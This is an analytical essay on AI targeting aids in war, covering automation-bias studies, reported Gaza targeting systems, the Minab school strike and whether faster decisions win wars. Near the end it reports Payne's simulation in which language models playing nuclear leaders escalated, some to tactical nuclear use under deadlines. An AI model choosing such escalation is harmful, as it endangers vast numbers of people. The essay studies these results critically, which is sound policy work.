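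Experts doing their own job seem less affected by time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside the image. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7 percent of cases someone whose first estimate was on the right side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 out of 280 cases both with and without the countdown, though these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

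The countdown did make those mistakes larger, with estimates off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. The pathologists also gave the AI more weight under the countdown, 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). More experienced pathologists relied on it less. The 7 percent is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be read directly as a miss rate.

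Older results conflict too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which hurried people relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. The timing of the pressure may explain part of the difference. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment in which giving people less time to reconsider their answers after seeing the advice usually reduced their reliance on it. Presumably, people who ran out of time kept their original answers.

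### Too little trust

Reviewers can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Making them more suspicious of machines would not prevent this error. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

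The missed-error formula doesn't count sound recommendations that reviewers reject. If 900 of 1,000 recommendations are sound and reviewers reject one in ten of those, 90 real targets escape or have to be reviewed again, and some of them could be missile launchers about to fire.

Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate the problem greatly. They appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those, which would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Most of those cadets probably already had the right answer and were recorded as rejecting the advice because the study counts advice as followed only when a person switches to it.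 Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, rather than because they distrust the AI.

There is somewhat better evidence that the pathologists distrusted the AI. Rosbach and colleagues thought the pathologists were reluctant to accept its advice when it contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. When following the AI did move their judgments across the clinical threshold, they corrected 29 mistakes and made 38 new ones, so their reluctance was reasonable.

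A target reviewer also needs to be willing to hold a target when the evidence is too thin. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which AI advice made people much less willing to withhold judgement. Offering them money for accuracy didn't restore that willingness to its level without AI, but it did lead them to override the AI more often and give more correct answers, which suggests that people can check better when they have a reason to.

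The effort of rejecting a recommendation also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work. Software that lets an officer approve a strike with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal could therefore lower *d* even when there is plenty of time.

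### From the laboratory to the command post

Laboratory figures may exaggerate how often officers would accept bad advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did detect bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the others used anonymous online workers, who have reason to finish quickly and little reason to care about the answer. The 59 percent from the alien puzzles is therefore probably too pessimistic for trained targeting staff.

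In other ways the experiments were easier than the real job. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, participants could find the correct answer on the screen by comparing the plane with the guide. A reviewer looking at a building may have only an old photograph and a summary written by the same software that recommended the strike. Real reviewers also work long shifts, face an enemy who tries to deceive them, and may never learn whether they were right.

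Headquarters can assign several people to check the same target, which most of these experiments didn't allow. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors and work independently, only 16 percent get past both. But if both rely on the same AI summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer may add very little.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst used AI to produce an intelligence report that wrongly identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Keating writes that the US military was preparing to board the ship and already had planes in the air when the error came to light.

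Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, but says CNN didn't report how the analyst used the AI or how the mistake was discovered. The analyst may have trusted a false answer, or asked a bad question and never looked at the sources. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". The false report got past any checks made before it circulated, but the operation took long enough for the military to find the mistake before anyone boarded the ship.

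## What happened to target verification in Gaza and Iran?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or approve an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that they aren't aiming at civilians or civilian objects. It also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, during the weeks of planning as well as at the moment of approval. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that lawyers widely regard these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. When in doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

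"Feasible" verification has no fixed minimum. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors, so the duty requires less when time is short. If a rocket crew will fire in five minutes, nobody can watch the site for two hours first. But a planner targeting a naval base that has stood in the same place for decades has time to look at a recent satellite picture. Just Security argues that the duty requires at least reasonably current data.

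It matters a lot whether the deadline comes from the enemy, as with the rocket crew, or from the attacker's own commander. A commander who decides to hit 1,000 targets on the first day of a war sets a deadline for their own staff, and Article 57 doesn't mention self-imposed deadlines. A large opening strike can have real military value, because air defences that survive the first night may shoot down pilots on the second. But that is a reason to hurry the verification of air defences, not of every building on the target list.

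Software can also make the duty more demanding. If a program can compare a whole target list with public maps in a minute, a commander who has that program can hardly argue that the comparison wasn't feasible.

### How many targets in Gaza?

The best-known figures on target production in Gaza come from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. He told the Israeli news site Ynet later that year that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza per year. He said that during the 11-day war of May 2021, an AI system produced 100 a day, and forces attacked half of them. Later reports identified the system as the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets to a human analyst.

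A hundred targets a day is 730 times the old rate, but that ratio overstates the software's effect. Kochavi was comparing ordinary years with 11 days of war, when an army has fresh intelligence and far more people looking for targets. The military had also set up a new targets directorate with hundreds of staff in 2019.

In the war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day. If the Gospel was still producing 100 a day, it supplied less than a quarter of them. The rest would have come from lists analysts had compiled earlier, from other systems or from troops on the ground.

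None of these figures shows how carefully anyone checked a target, and the evidence on that comes almost entirely from anonymous sources. Bo and Dorsey, in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, cite an unnamed Israeli official who told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that "there is no time to delve deep into the target" and that staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another unnamed source said that forces sometimes shelled an area based on a phone's rough location, killing civilians, because getting a more exact location would have taken longer.

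### Lavender and the military's denial

In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described another system, Lavender, to +972. It picked out people instead of buildings, and they said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. Commanders then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

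A companion program called "Where's Daddy?" signalled when a marked person had entered the family home. By these accounts, forces sometimes bombed the house without checking that the person was still inside. According to Bo and Dorsey, the officers also described a policy that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each low-level militant and another that favoured cheap unguided bombs for such targets.

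The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement that the Guardian published the same month. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the legal definitions, and require officers to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

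The military and the officers disagree about what Lavender is. Their accounts of how targets were checked could both be accurate, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Testimony from six insiders about their own conduct, some of it unflattering, is better evidence than a single leak. But outsiders can't check whether the six were typical, and the military hasn't published records of how long its analysts spent on each name.

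If the 90 percent figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Bo and Dorsey treat this as knowing in advance that one target in ten won't be legitimate. That slightly overstates the problem, because the duty to verify applies to each attack, and later checks could remove the errors. But a 20-second check of the person's sex would remove very few, since a militant and another man with a similar name or phone history would both pass it. The true error rate may also have been higher than 10 percent, because Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a clerk or a police officer could have links to it without being a lawful target.

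Bo and Dorsey build a broader legal argument on these accounts. They argue that if recommendations arrive faster than a person can examine them, human judgement may become impossible or meaningless, even where the procedure requires someone's approval. They expect time pressure to worsen automation bias, and a long list of targets to produce more strikes because people tend to act even when waiting would be wiser. They conclude that an officer in that position will struggle to meet the duty to verify targets or to take constant care. They want governments to negotiate rules for decision-support software at the United Nations, where talks have mostly dealt with autonomous weapons.

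Their legal reasoning is sound if the officers' accounts are true, but they present those accounts without the military's reply. They also acknowledge that very fast decisions threaten the duty of precaution whether or not anyone uses AI. Several of the practices they criticise, such as the limit of 20 civilian deaths, are choices commanders could have made with a paper list.

### The first 38 days in Iran

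The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces carried out about 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days, an average of 342 a day. In the first 24 hours they struck roughly 1,000 targets, about three times that daily average.

The Maven Smart System reportedly played a large role. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and US forces struck the same number. If both counts are right and refer to the same list, staff turned nearly every suggestion into a strike. It seems more likely that reporters conflated the number suggested with the number struck.

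Adm. Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that, according to Cooper, several kinds of AI software helped his forces choose what to strike, but the final decision stayed with people. There is no public evidence that his account is false, but it reveals little about how well anyone verified the targets.

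### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Just Security puts the death toll at at least 165. In a letter of 13 July, 25 U.S. senators cited reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children (U.S. Senate, 2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

Anyone can check some of the facts using satellite images and video. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards navy base and had once been part of it. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink decoration on its walls. The school had an online presence for years. Munitions experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to use in this war.

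The explanation for the mistake comes mostly from unnamed officials. They told the New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that it wasn't clear why nobody had double-checked the old information. According to Just Security's summary of the reporting, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still labelled the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers created coordinates from that label without comparing it with current images. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

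In 2019 an analyst noted that the naval site seemed to have become a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. But the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff later reviewed the site several times without correcting its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office warned of problems with the system in 2020.

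Old imagery can't be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that the pictures were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The school had been separate from the base since 2016 at the latest, so even those pictures should have shown a fence and a playground. The label was out of date, and the people who relied on it either didn't look at the pictures or didn't act on what they saw.

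The most serious allegation is that, in the days before the strike, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports this in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and included an instruction to verify the information again.

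The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. A hypothetical team of 20 analysts working eight-hour days could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in just over six days, so checking the first day's list again was probably possible. Target vetting, an optional procedure, tests the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether it used this procedure. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

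A shortage of trained people may have contributed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. But he also described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 it was hard to find anyone to do the work.

Just Security concludes that approving a strike on a fixed site based on such old data broke the duty to take precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached the same view in March. A war crime generally requires intent, which an outdated database entry doesn't show. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge because it requires only negligence. If commanders did ignore the warnings, that charge becomes easier to bring, although a warning that data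 are old is different from a warning that a building is a school.

The later missiles raise a separate question about constant care. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room. Investigators would need to establish whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike before the others arrived, or whether crews had launched all three on a fixed plan.

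### Where the inquiry stands

The Pentagon hasn't officially confirmed any of these findings. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported a formal investigation in March, and an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

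By early July CENTCOM still had the report, and the military hadn't ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented, but a US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the review. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. President Trump said that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

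In a letter of 8 October, members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor publicly accepted responsibility, and asked for a release date by 26 October (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still drawing up questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians in *Questions for Congress*.

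### Did AI play a part?

It isn't publicly settled whether AI played a part in the Minab strike. Investigators were reportedly examining whether an AI tool for analysing maps and imagery had contributed, although officials called that unlikely. AI was used heavily elsewhere in the campaign, but planners could have taken this target straight from the old database without using AI.

If AI was involved, an image model might have misclassified the school as a barracks, or Maven might have imported the DIA's incorrect label and ranked the building alongside real military sites. Just Security warns about the second possibility, in which the software gives an old human mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". A more accurate image model might prevent the first error, but it wouldn't help much with the second if nobody used it to check the building. A log of how the target moved from the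 database to the missile crew would show which of these happened, if either did.

If CNN's sources are right, the software did part of its job by flagging stale data, but senior people overruled the warnings. This doesn't fit the usual account of automation bias, although they may still have trusted the target list too much.

More automation might even have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a tool could have found this school, which was visible online. It would work less well for a clinic that opened last month and would achieve nothing if commanders dismissed its alerts.

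### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that doesn't write laws, held the hearing on 16 September 2026. The witnesses doubted that human approval ensures control because, as Oliverio reported, AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets leaves people less time to intervene. Critics applied this concern to software that only advises as well as to autonomous weapons.

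The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds targeting software. Their testimony is informed opinion. The warning is plausible given how often people in experiments followed a machine's wrong answer.

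The Minab school strike supports part of the warning even if no AI was involved. Cooper says humans make the final decisions, but the school was still hit. Just Security notes that a military lawyer who worked from the DIA's label wouldn't have found the mistake either.

### Which cause was it?

Speed, permissive rules, old data and pressure from commanders can all end in a bomb on the wrong building. The evidence for each is uneven:

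| Possible cause | Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Unnamed officers describe 20-second checks | Unnamed sources say commanders bypassed warnings for "expediency" |
| Permissive rules | Unnamed officers describe a limit of 20 civilian deaths per low-level militant | No known rule allowed a strike on a working school |
| Old data | A person may have left home before the bomb fell | The label was about ten years out of date |
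| Command pressure | An unnamed official says superiors judged staff by the number of targets | Unnamed sources describe a rush to supply targets |

Old data is the only cause the evidence nearly isolates, and only for Minab. If the database had correctly described the building as a school, planners would almost certainly have left it off the target list, however fast they were working.

The case for blaming speed is weaker but still substantial. With more time, or a commander willing to use the time available, someone might have followed the warnings and checked a recent image. But staff had already reviewed the site several times over the years, without wartime pressure, and had not changed the label. More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check evidence from outside the database.

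Speed and command pressure cannot be separated in either case. CNN's sources describe commanders who chose to hurry, and the official in Gaza complained about haste and target quotas together. To separate them, a researcher would need to compare similar targets that staff checked quickly for different reasons, some because the enemy was about to move and others because a superior wanted a longer list.

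In Gaza, the reported rules on civilian deaths could have mattered more than any mistake in identification. If 100 strikes on low-level militants each killed the maximum of 20 civilians, 2,000 civilians would die even if verification identified every target correctly. At a 10 percent error rate, ten of those strikes would target the wrong person. The 2,000 figure is an upper bound, because strikes often killed fewer civilians than the limit.

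Cuts to civilian-protection staff are another possible cause of the error in Iran. According to the House letter, CENTCOM's team reportedly shrank from more than ten people to one full-time employee, and the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from over 30 to seven. Part of their job was to know where schools were. A full team might have caught the error, but nobody has shown that it would have seen this target before the strike.

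Some civilian deaths in Iran seem to have been unrelated to target verification. On 1 September an explosion at a wedding in the town of Kuhestak killed five civilians. The Washington Post reported that US Navy aircraft had aimed six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. If so, the target may have been lawful, and the checks that could have helped were estimating the danger to neighbouring houses and finding out who had gathered in them that day.

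## Does deciding faster win wars?

Haste may have contributed to wrongful strikes in Gaza and Iran, but an army that acts too late also loses people. How much a buyer should pay for speed depends on how often an earlier decision changes the outcome. It does so most clearly when the enemy's actions or physical constraints limit the time available to decide.

### When the enemy sets the clock

A sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon until it is roughly 27 kilometres from a warship's radar. At 300 metres a second, it then reaches the ship in 90 seconds. A missile three times as fast takes 30 seconds, so a crew that needs half a minute to decide loses the ship even if it decides correctly. Navies therefore have a good reason, independent of any rhetoric, to let software handle most of the defence against such missiles.

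Mistakes at this speed still do serious harm. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system twice fired at friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites an investigation which found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". When a crew has no time to check a target, the engineers have to do more of the checking in advance. Militaries don't always wait for those checks. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that India deployed its Akashteer air defence system in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures for using it, and credits the system with a short-term advantage.

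Network defence has similar deadlines. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, summed up the case as "Speed wins, scale decides" in DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. In a May 2026 exercise about a cyber war in 2027, the Army considered how much freedom to give AI agents. Breaking Defense reported that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested commanders might accept more risk from the agents during a war than in peacetime.

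Targets that hide are a third case where deciding faster helps. During the Iran war, Iranian crews tried to fire concealed missiles and drones before American drones found them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a military analysis that called this contest a "90-second war". If a headquarters takes five minutes to approve a strike, the target will often be gone before the strike lands.

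Ukraine also has a fire-control system nicknamed "Uber for artillery", but AI has helped its forces in ways other than speeding up decisions. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed to get one to the target falls from nearly seven to between one and two. The unit destroys the target sooner because it launches fewer replacements, even if the pilot takes just as long to choose it. In the version of this navigation that Grossman and Goldman describe, a person selects the target while the radio link still works, and the software then steers the drone through the jamming.

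Some military authors make a broader case for speed. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, extends to all warfare the naval maxim that a fleet must strike effectively first, and deliberately keeps the word "effectively". Gallitelli also describes how American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy body counts to please their superiors, and cites a historian's finding that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. A goal of 1,000 decisions an hour could encourage units to exaggerate in the same way.

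The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025) argues that Australia and its partners can't outbuild China and so need an advantage in "precision, speed and coordination". Microsoft supported the series in which the article appeared, and the article recommends investing in secure cloud computing, which Microsoft sells. The argument could still be right, because a smaller force needs some way to make up for its numbers, but speed is only one of the three advantages the article lists.

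Falling behind a faster opponent is also dangerous. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American forces could face "shrinking windows of superiority" if adversaries field autonomous systems faster, adapt them sooner and build more of them. That is a better argument for faster fielding and higher production than for faster decisions.

### What the loop leaves out

John Boyd's loop came from air combat, where speed has unusual value. Two fighter pilots see the effect of each move within seconds, and the fight ends when one shoots the other down. A headquarters on the ground may wait hours to learn whether an attack worked. If it decides every hour but receives damage reports every six hours, most of its decisions rest on old information. Deciding faster won't help much until the reports arrive faster too.

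Deciding, the loop's third step, also depends on the second, orienting, which Boyd considered more important. AI now does some of the orienting by selecting what a commander sees. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) treats this as part of the advantage, since people can't follow events on land, at sea, in space and on networks all at once. That is true, but AI can also quickly give a commander a bad picture of those events.

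Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game they watched at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. A team planning operations in the Pacific asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a solution. Its plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed the problem thirty minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." They corrected it so late that they nearly lost the game. This is an anecdote about one team and a model that is now old, as Wilcox and Metcalf partly acknowledge. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a team that starts from a machine's plan could still be slow to abandon it.

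Software can also hide a good option by sorting the possibilities before the commander sees them and leaving some out, which War on the Rocks (2026) calls the "triage trap." This differs from automation bias because the commander can't weigh an option that isn't on the screen. The article mainly blames institutions that reward tempo over deliberation.

Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and quick-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first. AI Frontiers argues that this belief hastened the war, and that the technologies actually favoured the defence. The armies that had hurried to attack spent four years in trenches. AI may turn out differently, but the example is a good reason to doubt early confidence about whether a new technology will favour attack or defence.

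### When something else sets the pace

A faster decision gains little if the force then has to wait for aircraft, ammunition or permission. Suppose an air force has 3,000 missiles and receives 20 more a day. Its aircraft can fly 200 strikes a day, each using one missile, but its staff can approve only 100 targets a day.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the staff can approve per day | 100 | 1,000 |
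| Strikes per day at first | 100 | 200 |
| Days until the stockpile runs out | About 38 | About 17 |
| Strikes per day after that | 20 | 20 |
| Total strikes by day 60 | 4,200 | 4,200 |

The new software makes approval ten times as fast but only doubles the rate of strikes, because aircraft become the limit. It doesn't increase the total number of strikes by day 60. The software may still be worth buying, since destroying air defences in the first week can save pilots in the second. But if the force needs more strikes in total, it should buy missiles.

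The Iran campaign seems to have hit a similar limit. Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day was almost 15 times the average number of daily strikes in the first 38 days. The comparison is rough, because staff may reject many of the targets they process, and Iran may not have had many more targets worth hitting. Still, doubling Maven's capacity would probably have made little difference.

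Steckler points out that the faster and larger air campaign hadn't led to strategic success. A slower campaign might have gone worse, but the case shows that a force can improve its targeting enormously without getting the political result it wants.

Production is harder to speed up than software. Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023, aimed to deliver several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025, but Steckler reports that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by then. Steckler expects a major war to remove many bureaucratic obstacles but not all the industrial ones, partly because American drone makers would need substitutes that don't yet exist for Chinese components.

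### Where AI saved time in 2026

If supply or staff work is the bottleneck, AI may help more there than in targeting. The evidence so far is mixed and mostly comes from officials describing their own programmes. Mitchell (2026) reported on two of them in November, in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*.

Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" by taking a huge burden off analysts. Damchik was much less impressed by promises to automate intelligence analysis, saying that this "doesn't exist today". In Damchik's view, AI could speed up research and searches, but people still had to work out what the findings meant. This may understate what current models can do, since they can draft an analysis. It is better evidence of what the Army's intelligence staff are willing to rely on.

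Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, named personnel work and logistics as areas where AI had helped. The main benefit was freeing people from low-value tasks to do work that needs human attention. Neither official said how many hours AI had saved, so we can't tell from their accounts which use helped most.

Wargaming has also become quicker. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) describes experiments at the US Army's staff college in which AI sped up the games and let planners explore many more options. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reported that players using the WarMatrix system completed more than six moves, each representing 24 hours of war. This shows a speedup only if the same players would complete fewer moves without the system.

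This is probably one of the better uses of speed, because a staff can spend the time saved on testing more plans.

### What waiting can buy

Soldiers use the term "tactical patience" for deliberately waiting before they act. Stewart and Hinds argue that extra time lets a force see more, understand more and develop more options. Another unit might move into a better position, for example, or civilians might leave after a warning.

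A computer can't speed up all the work behind a decision to strike, because analysts can only learn the "pattern of life" around a house by watching it in real time. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds point out that older video wouldn't have been a substitute, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people in the city behaved.

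They also doubt the claim that AI will create time for patience by speeding up the earlier steps. People need time throughout the process, they argue, and a planner who didn't help develop a plan will understand it less well. This warning is fair for planning but weaker for clerical work such as searching for files.

The value of waiting depends on what the enemy might do in the meantime. Suppose officers think there is a 60 percent chance that a car contains a bomb that would kill 50 people, and a 40 percent chance that it contains ten civilians. Striking now would kill four civilians on average (0.4 × 10). An hour of watching would reveal which it is, but if there is a bomb, it might go off during that hour. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting would kill an average of 0.6 × *q* × 50 people, or 30*q*. Waiting kills fewer people on average when *q* is below about 13 percent. Software that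 estimated *q* well would be more useful here than software that recommended a strike sooner.

Opponents can exploit a force that never waits. Steckler describes US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russia and Ukraine both use inflatable and plywood decoys, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. A decoy that seems about to move is especially useful against a hurried opponent, because it makes the opponent think there is little time to fire. Decoys also waste missiles, and a force may be limited more by its supply of missiles than by how fast it makes decisions.

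Deception doesn't always favour the slower side, though. Software that compares a decoy's heat, shape and radio signals in a second may expose a fake that would have fooled a tired analyst for an hour. The outcome depends on whether the force has more than one kind of evidence before it fires.

### When two fast systems meet

Speed can help one side win a battle and still make a war more dangerous for both. In a crisis, leaders use pauses to find out whether an attack was deliberate, talk to the other side and reconsider their first ideas. AI Frontiers notes that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis and later dropped them. Annett, by contrast, lists AI's ability to "compress opportunities for political intervention" among its advantages. Leaders in a crisis between nuclear powers may badly need those opportunities,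 though Annett does want people to control decisions that carry a risk of escalation.

Writers often compare the danger of a "flash war", in which one side's automatic defences react to the other's, to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. In the crash, trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. The comparison makes the mechanism clear but offers little evidence of how likely a flash war is. It also understates the harm, because military losses such as a sunken ship can't be reversed the way a fall in share prices can.

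Some of the time pressure on leaders comes from weapons rather than decision software. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons cut this to under ten minutes because they avoid detection for longer. A leader facing such a weapon might reasonably want faster analysis, but the warning could be wrong. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust a better machine too much to do the same.

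Horowitz nevertheless thinks the outcome depends mostly on whether a country is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. A confident country can wait, so it has less reason to hand decisions to machines. Horowitz also says there isn't yet enough evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability. For now, researchers have to rely on games.

Keating took part in a wargame with human players at Stanford's Hoover Institution and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The players advised China's president during a crisis over Taiwan. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all the ships in the region and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group required a person to give the final order to fire. The organisers' script had the system malfunction anyway, kill American personnel and bring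 the two countries close to war, so the game can't show how often such a malfunction would happen. The players' choice does suggest that people may keep the decision to fire for themselves even when speed is tempting.

Some experts also worry that deciding much faster than an opponent could cause a disaster even if it works as promised. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if AI helped the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

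Older wargames with human players gave mixed results about the risk. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in an exploratory wargame. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from 2023, in which 29 experienced players managed a crisis with a fictional nuclear rival. Organisers randomly assigned them to groups that either knew or didn't know how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' initial strategies didn't differ significantly, but the sample was small and the experiment didn't vary how fast anyone had to act.

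The most detailed recent simulation used AI models instead of human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, nine open-ended and 12 with deadlines. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| | Open-ended games | Games with deadlines |
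|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| How often GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2's win rate | 0% | 75% |
| Claude's median peak escalation | About 850 | About 850 |

Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios might explain part of the large change in GPT-5.2. The samples are also tiny (17 percent seems to be one appearance out of six). More importantly, the deadline was a final turn by which a side had to win, and it didn't give the models less time to think about each move. The result therefore suggests that a losing side may gamble as time runs out, but it provides little evidence about the effect of deciding in ten seconds instead of ten minutes.

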